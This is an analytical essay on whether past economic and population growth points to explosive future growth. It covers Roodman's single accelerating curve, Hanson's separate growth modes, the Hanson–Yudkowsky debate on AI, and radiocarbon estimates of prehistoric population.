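Two other results show where the equation fails. When Roodman ran it with a starting date of a million years ago, it gave a 98 per cent chance that the economy would never take off. Either people were extremely lucky or the equation leaves out something important, and he thinks it surely leaves things out. The fit to income per person implies infinite income in 2028, but the same fit, started in 10,000 BCE, puts the median date for this at about 6800 BCE. A single accelerating equation can't easily produce ten thousand years of nearly constant income followed by two centuries of rapid growth.

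### Why 2047

A reader can do a simpler version of the forecast by hand. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.55</sup>, or 0.683, times as long as the one before. GWP doubled in the 19 years to 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, then nine, then six, then four, and so on. All the remaining doublings together would take

19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years,

which puts infinity in 2060.

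The median in the full model is 13 years earlier because the model predicts growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. With Roodman's fitted constants, and GWP in billions, the predicted growth rate for 2019 is 0.000147 × 73,640<sup>0.552</sup>, or about 7 per cent a year. By the rule for years left, a growth rate of 7 per cent with this B leaves about 25 years, so GWP would reach infinity in 2044. The random shocks move the median to 2047. GWP actually grew by only 2.9 per cent between 2018 and 2019. A forecast that started from that rate would put infinity more than 60 years away, in the 2080s.

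All of these dates use the same B, and so the same estimate of how strongly growth has depended on size over 12,000 years. They differ depending on whether the economy is expected to return at once to the long-run curve or to start from its present, lower speed. Growth since 2019 is more consistent with the lower speed. On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, GWP would have risen by about 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025, but it rose by roughly a fifth.

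### Output in the nineteenth century

Roodman plots gross world product against the number of years left before 2047, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which makes a long acceleration look almost inevitable, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But the vertical axis spans 15.5 doublings, so an economy twice as large as the line predicts would sit only about a fifteenth of the graph's height above it.

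Roodman also ran a stricter test, which measured how unusual each figure was given only the earlier ones. For 1820, he fitted the equation to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths for the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the most recent growth. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one high result would not make the next more likely. Roodman concludes that economic growth in the 19th century broke with the past. His evidence therefore supports a long acceleration, but not the claim that one smooth curve accounts for the industrial revolution. Robin Hanson, an economist, instead fits the same history with a series of separate growth eras.

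Supporters of a single curve can still explain the sudden rise in living standards. Population can keep pace with output only while output grows slowly. Once output grows faster than population can, income per person has to rise, even if nothing unusual happens to total output at that moment. This probably explains only part of the change. World population grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year between 1820 and 1913 and later grew more than three times as fast, so population growth in the 19th century was well below any biological limit.

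### The slowdown since the 1960s

The world population curve was the first of these to stop fitting the data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the dates when population reached each billion, up to six billion in 1999. Population reached seven billion in 2011 and eight billion in 2022. The table compares the intervals between these dates with those from von Foerster's formula.

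| Increase in world population | Years by the formula | Actual years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 90 | 123 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 30 | 33 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 15 | 14 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 9 | 13 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 6 | 12 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 4 | 12 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 3 | 11 |

Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, and in about 1974 it fell below the rate that the formula required. But the population was already larger than the formula predicted, and it stayed larger until the mid-1990s. For some twenty years, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was accurate or even too low. At the start of October 2026, six weeks before von Foerster's date, the formula predicted about 1.5 trillion people, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

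Output has departed from its curve less sharply. GWP grew by 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, 3.1 per cent from 1973 to 2000, and 3.7 per cent from 2000 to 2019. These rates are high by earlier standards, but every figure since 1990 that Roodman tested fell low in the range his model predicted from earlier data. Growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

The most natural explanation is that the demographic transition broke Kremer's loop between people and inventions around 1960, which took both population and output off their hyperbolic paths. If so, there is no reason to expect output to accelerate again unless something else, such as AI, takes the place of extra inventors.

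Roodman's figures partly support this explanation. GWP growth was about 1.2 percentage points lower in 2000–2019 than in 1950–1973. Slower population growth directly accounts for about three-fifths of the difference, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest. A shortage of new inventors might explain some of that remainder, but income per person grew faster after 2000 than between 1973 and 2000, even though population growth kept falling. Much of that faster growth came from countries such as China, which were adopting methods already used elsewhere. The number of researchers has also risen much faster than the population, so population is a poorer guide to the supply of new ideas than it was in 1700.

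### A peak instead of an infinity

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reanalyzed the population data with 63 more years of figures than von Foerster had and found that no single hyperbola fits them all. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, the population grew roughly exponentially, taking about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693 the population switched to a much steeper curve, which fits the figures from 1700 to 2000 and would reach infinity in 2030. He attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels.

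By Yakovenko's fit, extrapolating the curve has given a date near our own time only since industrialization began. If he is right, a well-informed forecaster in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries. His older figures come from a different compilation than Roodman's, and he judged the fits largely by how well they matched on graphs, so the exact dates deserve little weight. But he and Roodman used different methods, one on population and the other on output, and both found a break at about the same time.

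Yakovenko also proposes a change that keeps the curve from reaching infinity. On the original hyperbola, population is 263 billion divided by the years left until 2030. He replaces the years left with √((2030 − t)<sup>2</sup> + 32<sup>2</sup>), which is nearly the same number when 2030 is far away but never falls below 32. Population then peaks in 2030 at 263 billion / 32, or about 8.2 billion. The modified curve matches the data from 1700 to 2023 well.

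The forecast is weaker than the fit. Squaring the distance from 2030 makes the curve symmetrical, so the peak in that year comes from his choice of formula rather than from the data. The same symmetry would bring the population down to about 5.8 billion by 2062, a fall of nearly 2.5 billion in 32 years. He put the 2023 population at 8.06 billion, and it has been growing by at least 70 million a year, so it will pass his maximum in about 2026, if it hasn't already. The United Nations, which projects population from birth and death rates by age and country, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

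### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman thinks the long-run curve still matters despite the slowdown. He takes the fact that it reaches infinity as evidence that the world economy is unstable. Johansen and Sornette had a similar view, that the date when the curve reaches infinity marks a change to a different kind of behaviour.

His argument rests on a fuller version of his toy economy, with the same four inputs. Economists since Robert Solow in the 1950s have usually assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Growth in their models settles to a steady rate only because of this assumption. When Roodman let output fund improvements in technology, as it funds everything else, steady growth almost never appeared. The simulated economy either shrank towards nothing or grew without limit.

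In Roodman's simulations, small differences in starting conditions decided whether the economy took off or stayed poor. He started one simulation with a large population and 0.03117 units each of capital, skills and technology, and the economy stagnated for centuries before taking off in about 1800. When he lowered the three starting amounts to 0.03107, it fell into a poverty trap and never escaped. He set most of the other numbers from modern statistics or earlier studies, but chose the starting amounts to make the take-off happen at about the right time. The simulation therefore shows what such an economy can do, rather than reconstructing what happened.

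A common objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. In Roodman's model this slows growth but needn't stop the acceleration, because a larger economy can also spend more on research. In his example, the tendency to accelerate would disappear only if each doubling of technology made further advances about 500 times as expensive, whereas US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a factor of about eight.

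Natural resources are a more serious problem for the model. In another version, Roodman added a stock of resources that renews itself by 0.1 per cent a year and that economic activity uses up. The slow renewal at first helped the economy, bringing the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output soared, it used up resources much faster than they could recover, and then crashed almost to zero. The rates of renewal and depletion were illustrative, so the result is not an estimate of how likely a collapse is. This version also assumes that people would keep using up resources at the same rate per unit of output as the economy collapsed, which Roodman hopes is unrealistic. He wanted to show only that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting infinite output, and that the impossible forecast is therefore not by itself a reason to reject all such models.

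Instability is a loose forecast, since a boom, a collapse or an erratic mixture of the two would all confirm it. It does make long, steady growth unlikely, but the world economy has grown roughly steadily since 1973. American output per person has grown even more steadily, averaging 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while the country's population growth has dropped from 2.9 per cent a year to 0.7. Roodman replies that nobody has as simple a theory for this steadiness as for acceleration, and that it could be a pause of a century or so. His own table shows a precedent, with growth slowing for most of the first millennium CE and then picking up again. During that pause, though, people with more food were still raising more children, whereas since the 1960s richer societies have mostly had fewer.

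## World output as a series of separate growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the whole history of the world economy as a few growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, and estimated those doubling times from data. He combined historians' long-standing division of the past into eras of hunting, farming and industry with economists' usual assumption that growth within a period is exponential. Anyone who fits a single accelerating curve instead has to treat the surge of the 19th century and the fairly steady growth of the last fifty years as accidents. Roodman notes that Hanson was also the first to study output, rather than population, over so long a span.

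### Three growth modes

Hanson revised the paper several times. The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world output, from 2 million BCE to 2000. Most come from DeLong (1998), but for the years before 10,000 BCE Hanson replaced Deevey's old guesses with two more recent population estimates.

In his model, a faster way of growing starts as a tiny part of the economy. For a long time it makes almost no difference to the total, but it keeps doubling at its own rate and eventually outgrows everything else. Farming populations, for example, seem to have multiplied for several thousand years before they outweighed the foragers. To combine the old part of the economy, x, with the new part, y, Hanson used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

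total = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>.

If a is 1, the total is the sum of the parts, so parts of 300 and 400 make 700. If a is 2, they make 500, and if a is very large, they make just over 400, the size of the larger part. Values above 1 suit activities that compete, as farmers and hunters competed for land. Values below 1 suit activities that help each other, as when machines improve farming and better farming frees workers for factories.

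The value of a also determines how abruptly growth speeds up. The total grows at a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, and the weight of the new part is

y<sup>a</sup> / (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>).

Suppose the new part is now ten times as large as the old. If *a* is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the change to farming, the new part's weight is 99.6 per cent, so the change is almost complete. If *a* is 0.094, his estimate for the change to industry, the new part's weight is only 55 per cent.

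| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | (about 16, of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 | 144 times |

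The brain figures come from fossils and give the size of the largest animal brain at each date. Hanson thought brain growth was the relevant kind of growth before there were people, although it is not economic output. Including it gave him one more speed-up to compare.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is much shorter than that of the world economy, which was then doubling about every 15 years. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that the world was in the middle of a long transition. With his constants, the industrial part had a weight of about 45 per cent in 2000, which gives the whole economy a doubling time of 14 years. The weight takes more than four centuries to rise from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, from about 1800 to the 2230s. The fit therefore makes the industrial revolution a very gradual step and implies that growth should still be speeding up. It also implies that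 output should have risen by about 40 per cent between 2019 and 2025, roughly twice as much as it did.

If industry began to dominate only in 2020, the "old" part must also include much of what people ordinarily call industry. Hanson therefore looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years long before the world economy was, and found it in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers had doubled every ten years. He tentatively suggested that the new mode was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

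The final version, Hanson (2000), dates from December of that year. Its abstract is more cautious about another mode, which the pattern now only "weakly suggests", but gives a doubling time in days rather than the May version's weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited the 2000 paper in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives the same three doubling times as the May version.

### Two weeks or four years

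Hanson then asked what would happen if the next speed-up resembled a past one. If growth sped up by a factor of 246, as it did from hunting to farming, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) to 1.3 weeks. If it sped up by a factor of 144, as it did from farming to industry, the doubling time would fall to 2.3 weeks.

An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow by a factor of nearly seven million in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent (for example, from 5 per cent a year to 5.3 per cent). By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

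The precision of the estimate, which Hanson called remarkable, depends on the formula. He also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which sets a to 1 throughout. This formula has the same number of adjustable constants and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. Its hunting and farming modes are similar to those in the first formula, but it splits industry into a mode that doubles every 58 years, dominant from 1730, and one that doubles every 15 years, dominant from 1903.

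| Past speed-up repeated | Next doubling time, three modes | Next doubling time, four modes |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | 1 year |
| Earlier to later industry | – | 4 years |

The shortest and longest of these differ by a factor of about 160. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, close to the lower limit in some definitions of transformative AI, while the two-week figures imply much faster growth than those definitions require. Hanson preferred the three-mode fit because he could not say what the 58-year mode was, and it seemed only to make the transition gradual. That is a sensible reason, but the figures give little basis for choosing between the two versions.

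Hanson repeated the exercise using only data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred three-mode fit predicted 22-fold. The three-mode fit got industry's doubling time almost right, at 6.4 years, but it predicted that industry would become dominant around 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data did. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of speed.

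His dates for the next transition support this. He assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. By 2000, industry had already lasted for more doublings than either hunting or farming, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size instead gave 2072. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part after it became dominant gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the four-mode fit gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Three of these ten dates had passed without a transition before he published them.

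The estimated speeds also changed between drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (June 1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. The table in his March 2000 draft, as quoted in a mailing list message, had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The second was only about ten times as fast as the first. Repeating that speed-up would give the next mode a doubling time of about seven months.

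By May, the hunting era was a single mode again, but it rested on only three population figures: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, half a million in 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. The first and last imply a doubling time of 230,000 years. The middle figure is the only check that growth was steady in between, and it is Weiss's estimate, which Roodman found to be about twenty times too low. If there were already ten million people by 750,000 BCE, the population had no net growth over the rest of the hunting era. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that data on foragers and early farmers are poor. He still expected that, within a century or so, the economy would switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch would take less than five years.

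### One curve or several

Hanson compared his fits with a simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, against less than 2 for each of his. (These must presumably be percentages of the logarithm of output. In DeLong's series, income per person fell by 14 per cent between the years 1 and 350, while population grew little. A steady farming mode would have raised total output by 30 per cent.)

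The comparison favours Hanson in another way, because his fits have eight adjustable constants each and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised this in an exchange under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel's critique of the evidence for hyperbolic growth. A model with more constants can fit a wider range of data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Even someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely has to divide the probability of separate modes among many more combinations of constants, which leaves less for the combination that fits.

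Christiano also argued that a few exponentials are a terrible fit for the data after 1500, which are the best available. He suspected that people take separate eras seriously mainly because they grew up hearing about revolutions. He thought Garfinkel could not dismiss the early population figures as guesswork and then rely on a tradition based on similar guesswork.

Garfinkel thought growth within each era was probably messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed, rather than cleanly exponential. He believed in separate eras because growth seemed to work differently in each. Foragers on the move could not accumulate much. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and acquired draught animals, but their energy came from plants and muscle. Organised research contributed almost nothing before the industrial era. He thought it would be surprising if one equation with fixed constants described growth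 in all these conditions. He also saw no reason why the data after 1500, which covered a messy transition lasting several centuries, should look like two exponentials added together, and he thought the population boost from potatoes and maize from the Americas was partly a fluke.

Christiano was willing to accept farming as a real break. If total food is what people find plus what they grow, and only the amount they grow increases, growth speeds up once that amount becomes large. But Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial societies, and Christiano replied that having so many differences makes a sudden change less likely unless something causes them all to change together. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of such a cause. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it worth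 inventing labour-saving machines, and the machines then made further research profitable. This account is plausible, but several of its steps took a century or more, so it fits a gradual acceleration equally well.

British figures make any break between growth eras hard to date. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022), an essay that forecasts AI's effects by treating farming and industry as sudden changes of phase, a commenter cited output growth of about 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2 per cent from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6 per cent, output doubles in little more than a century, whereas in other farming societies it took over a thousand years. Either Britain left the farming mode long before it had factories, or those three centuries were a separate mode. Its author, who had dated the break to the 1600s, conceded that the figures favoured a smoother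 model.

Later British figures fit the hyperbolic model poorly. After adjusting for inflation, income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000. It grew about twice as fast in the 20th century as in the 19th, whereas the model implied roughly four times as fast. Hanson's model has a similar problem, because it implies that world growth is rising towards nearly 12 per cent a year. The recent steady growth would be unsurprising only in a version where industry reached its present growth rate decades ago, and that version is closer to the four-mode sum, which Hanson liked less.

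Roodman, who also joined the discussion, was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that all these episodes are in the past. But he knew of no simple theory that would produce them. In Hanson's formula, industry already exists as a tiny part of the economy two million years ago and grows at its own fixed rate until it is large enough to notice, regardless of what happens in the rest of the economy. Roodman wanted equations in which the current state of the economy determines how it grows next.

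He also doubted that separate modes avoid a singularity. If each mode is 150 times as fast as the last, a doubling time of two weeks is followed by one of about two hours, and then by one of less than a minute. If every mode lasts for nine doublings, the whole infinite series takes a little more than four months. Hanson didn't extend the series this way. He assumed that growth would reach physical limits, and pointed out that even an economy with a "slow" doubling time of two years would double twenty times in only forty years.

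The choice between one curve and several therefore matters less to a forecaster than the argument over it suggests. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that separate modes would somewhat weaken but not overturn his case for explosive growth this century, although he sees no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel suggests simply asking how likely a growth rate that has jumped twice is to jump at least once more, and thinks the answer should be above 50 per cent. This is a reasonable use of two cases, but it does not tell us when the next jump would come, and the first two were several thousand years apart.

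### Whether AI belongs with farming and industry

Output figures can't show what would start the next mode. In 2000, Hanson's main candidate was computers that could replace most human labour. Computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, much faster than the economy. The number of scientific journals had also been growing much faster than the economy in 1750. But Hanson wrote that processes which outpace the economy almost always slow down once the economy's size limits them, and that they very rarely speed up everything else.

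This qualification weakens the comparison with farming and industry. Hanson's class contains only the changes that did transform growth. Someone in 1900 who saw electricity spreading much faster than the economy grew might have put it in the same class. Electricity did contribute to decades of rapid growth, but growth did not speed up anywhere near a hundredfold. The past speed-ups can indicate how fast growth might become if AI starts a new mode, but not how likely AI is to start one.

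In 2008 Hanson debated the use of these comparisons with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote for the same blog. Hanson took the outside view. Human brains, farming and industry had each made growth far faster, and he expected machine intelligence, probably as computer emulations of human brains, to speed up the whole economy similarly.

Yudkowsky objected that an outside view works only when the new case arises in the same way as the old ones. A student can use the last ten essays to predict when the next will be finished, because the same habits produce them all. But natural selection produced the human brain, while people whose brains had hardly changed developed farming and industry. He used Plato's *Phaedo* to show how easily a reference class can mislead. In it, Socrates argues that the living must come from the dead, since waking comes from sleeping and the larger from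 the smaller. His many examples don't support that conclusion, because death doesn't work like sleep.

Yudkowsky relied instead on Good's idea of a machine that improves its own intelligence, something neither farmers nor factory owners could do. He thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and have much the same structure, yet humans can do far more.

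Hanson replied that it is easy to invent abstractions but hard to know which ones to trust. Economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many ordinary cases and found that progress mostly comes from large numbers of small improvements that spread through trade and copying. Nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement in that way. No single village or firm had taken over the world during earlier transitions, so Hanson did not expect a single AI project to do so.

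The two men disagreed less about speed than about how widely the gains would spread. An economy that doubles every two weeks would seem explosive to anyone living in it, even if thousands of firms shared the growth. Other countries did copy British industry, which gives Hanson some support, but copying took most of a century, and by 1900 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land. Two or three past transitions are too few to rule out one in which the gains were less widely shared. In 2008, neither side had an example of a machine that had substantially improved its own intelligence.

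Bostrom used Hanson's modes more sparingly, in a few paragraphs at the start of *Superintelligence*. He first wrote that a few hundred thousand years ago, the economy took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence. By 5000 BCE it took two centuries, and by the time of the book it took ninety minutes. He then gave Hanson's three doubling times, explained that the world had not yet reached the 6.3-year rate, and said that output would double about every two weeks if another transition of similar size occurred.

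Bostrom admitted that this seemed fantastic, but thought people in earlier eras would have found it just as absurd that the economy could double several times in one lifetime. That is a good reason not to reject a growth rate merely because it is unfamiliar, but it is not a reason to expect such growth, and Bostrom didn't claim it was. He wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not depend on fitting curves to past growth, and he devoted most of the book to what such machines might be able to do and how people might control them.

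## Archaeological evidence on growth before industry

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's single curve differ on the thousands of years between the first farms and the first factories. In Roodman's model, growth kept speeding up, apart from random ups and downs, while in Hanson's it stayed close to one farming rate. Population figures ought to settle the question, but Hanson (2000) and Roodman both took theirs for most of this period, directly or indirectly, from the same source, McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Archaeologists have since found another way to estimate population, by counting radiocarbon dates.

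### The sources of the early figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. The alternative was that growth was slow until a single change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Both accounts imply that growth was much faster after 1800 than before 1500, so choosing between them requires the earlier figures.

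Garfinkel found those figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane later examined the atlas in detail in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He points out that it gives Burma's population back to 400 BC, although the earliest evidence it mentions is a count of houses in 1783. The atlas also gives 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones seem to have based their estimates partly on how many people they thought a type of economy could feed, so economic measures that use their population figures partly reflect their opinions.

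What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers six compilations for population alone, but they are not all independent. HYDE, a widely used database of past population and land use, draws on the atlas, and Maddison changed only 23 per cent of the atlas's figures for the year 1000.

Garfinkel also used population figures up to 1700 to fit the formula in which the growth rate is proportional to size raised to a power B. He estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That rules out a growth rate proportional to population (B = 1), but not exponential growth (B = 0). The top of the range is close to the 0.56 that Roodman found for population over the whole period, so the test can barely distinguish steady growth from a substantial acceleration. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was clearly above zero, but mainly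 because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

Including later centuries makes B larger without helping to choose between the accounts. If a population didn't grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2 per cent a year, the same method would still give a B above zero. Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's fit to the full series showed only that growth had increased. Roodman thought this was too harsh, because Kremer had also checked the pattern of his errors. Such checks can reveal a curve of the wrong shape, which tends to be too high for long stretches and then too low for others.

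### How one figure can reverse the result

Christiano thought a regression on so many poor figures was the wrong test, and preferred to compare growth over the longest possible intervals, which requires only three numbers. The atlas gives about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table has the same first and last figures but a different middle one.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 | Growth after AD 1 |
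|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (atlas) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years | Faster |
| 231 million (Maddison) | 1,710 years | 1,700 years | The same |
| 255 million (atlas plus half) | 1,670 years | 2,030 years | Slower |

Raising the population estimate for AD 1 by half makes growth slow down after that date instead of speeding up, and using Maddison's figure makes the growth rate almost constant. An error in the earliest estimate matters less because its effect is spread over ten thousand years. If there were only 2 million people in 10,000 BC, the first doubling time in the top row would fall to about 1,560 years, and growth would still speed up after AD 1.

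McEvedy and Jones defended their low population figure for AD 1 partly because it suited "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Because they chose the figure partly to fit the curve, it cannot be evidence for the curve. Christiano accepted the criticism of the data and agreed that an error of this size would be enough to reverse the comparison. He thought the true error could easily be larger.

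### Counting radiocarbon dates

Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, carbon-14. After they die it decays, and about half is gone after 5,700 years. A laboratory can therefore estimate the age of charcoal, bone or seeds from the carbon-14 that remains. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so archaeologists convert the estimate to calendar years with a calibration curve, built largely from tree rings. Each sample has a range of possible dates, some more probable than others.

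To track changes in a region's population, archaeologists add up these probabilities for hundreds or thousands of samples found there. They assume that twice as many people burn about twice as much wood and leave about twice as many bones. They can use the sum to judge whether the population doubled, but not how large it was.

Several things besides population affect the count. Older material has had longer to rot or wash away, so a standard correction counts a sample from 13,000 years ago about 2.4 times as heavily as one from 6,000 years ago. Irregularities in the calibration curve can bunch dates together and create false spikes. Archaeologists also take many samples from sites that interest them and none from most others. *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, a study of Atlantic Iberia, reduces this problem by keeping one randomly chosen date for each 30-year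 phase of a site. After this and other checks, 284 of its 371 dates remained. *A model of long-term population growth*, which covers central western Argentina, groups dates by site and averages 200 simulated curves.

Changes in how people live are harder to correct for. Farmers who stay in one village may leave either more or less datable rubbish per person than foragers who move camp. Christiano distrusted the method mainly because this makes the count least reliable when a society takes up farming, which is when researchers most want to measure growth.

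The method also works poorly for recent periods, because archaeologists can often date finds from coins or written records instead of sending samples to a laboratory. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that its central Mediterranean curve becomes harder to interpret after about 2,700 years ago. In regions like this one, radiocarbon therefore can't establish how many people were alive in AD 1, the most important number in the table above.

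### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from foraging societies in Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by 0.041 ± 0.003 per cent a year. It doubled about every 1,700 years and grew roughly 18-fold over the period. Leaving out the correction for decay raised the rate only to 0.053 per cent.

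Zahid and colleagues then compared the growth rate of foragers in Wyoming and Colorado with published radiocarbon estimates for Australia, North America as a whole and Europe. The Europeans were farming or taking up farming at the time, but their numbers grew at about the same rate as the foragers'. The team concluded that something common to the whole species, such as the global climate or human biology, had controlled long-run growth. The archaeologist Robert Bettinger supported the main finding in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

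This steady growth is hard to reconcile with a strong hyperbolic trend. If the growth rate were proportional to population size, a population 18 times larger would have grown 18 times as fast. With a B of 0.55, it would still have grown nearly five times as fast. Kremer's rule applies to everyone who shares ideas, which would include people well beyond two American states. But the record for all of North America also shows no lasting acceleration between 13,000 and 800 years ago.

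The result also fits poorly with Hanson's model. His hunting mode doubled every 224,000 years, but the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 130 times as fast. These foragers had reached a largely empty continent fairly recently, and the climate was warming, so much of the speed-up that Hanson attributes to farming might have come from the end of the Ice Age. That would make farming a less useful precedent for how a new technology affects growth.

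Zahid and colleagues also calculated a growth rate of 0.043 per cent from HYDE's world totals for 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. They considered this an independent check because those totals don't come from radiocarbon dates. But HYDE draws on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and Guinnane argues that McEvedy and Jones wanted their figures to show roughly constant growth before the late Middle Ages. That assumption may partly explain why the two rates agree. The local record is also less regular than the average suggests. Between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, the count for Wyoming and Colorado levelled off and then fell, perhaps because people moved away. Zahid and colleagues left those years out when they calculated the local rate.

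### Booms when farming arrived

Studies of shorter periods do find that farming sped up population growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon counts with cemeteries, where a larger share of young skeletons indicates more births per woman. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* places the change in growth about a century after the first rice farming. In Britain and Ireland, the number of radiocarbon dates rose sharply between about 4000 and 3850 BC, as cereal farming arrived.

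These booms can be consistent with the slow average that Zahid and colleagues found. A population that triples in 300 years and then stays level for 2,400 years has grown by 0.04 per cent a year overall. Some early farming populations shrank after growing. In the central Mediterranean, the count rose from 8,100 years ago to a peak about 7,500 years ago, then declined for a thousand years. Nobody knows whether such declines are a normal result of early farming or depend on local conditions. Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to estimate how common they were worldwide in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*.

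Garfinkel considered short regional surges evidence for distinct transitions. Christiano wasn't persuaded, because he had simulated models in which growth accelerates continuously but with large random shocks, and individual runs often looked like two separate exponentials joined together. He also noticed that the studies tended to attribute each surge to the start of "intensive agriculture", although some kind of farming had usually begun earlier. If researchers date intensive farming from the moment growth takes off, it will always seem to cause the take-off. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether they had done this.

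Roodman, by contrast, called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of the review, because it suggested that farming brought a separate acceleration in each region. If so, world population could have grown quite smoothly even though no single region's did, because the regions accelerated at different times.

### Why prehistoric foragers grew so slowly

Most estimates of prehistoric growth are far below those for foragers in recent times, although the two ranges overlap. The table uses rates collected by Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* *so different?*

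| Population | Evidence | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ache, Paraguay | Population estimates, 1930–1970 | 2% | 35 years |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Several methods | 1.6% | 44 years |
| Agta, Philippines | Censuses, 1950–1965 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| Dobe !Kung, southern Africa | Births and deaths | 0.26% | 270 years |
| Bighorn Basin, Wyoming, fastest period | Radiocarbon | 0.31% | 225 years |
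| Australia, last 5,000 years | Radiocarbon | 0.04% | 1,750 years |

A population of 100 growing by 1 per cent a year would reach billions within 2,000 years, which never happened. Anthropologists call this discrepancy the forager population paradox.

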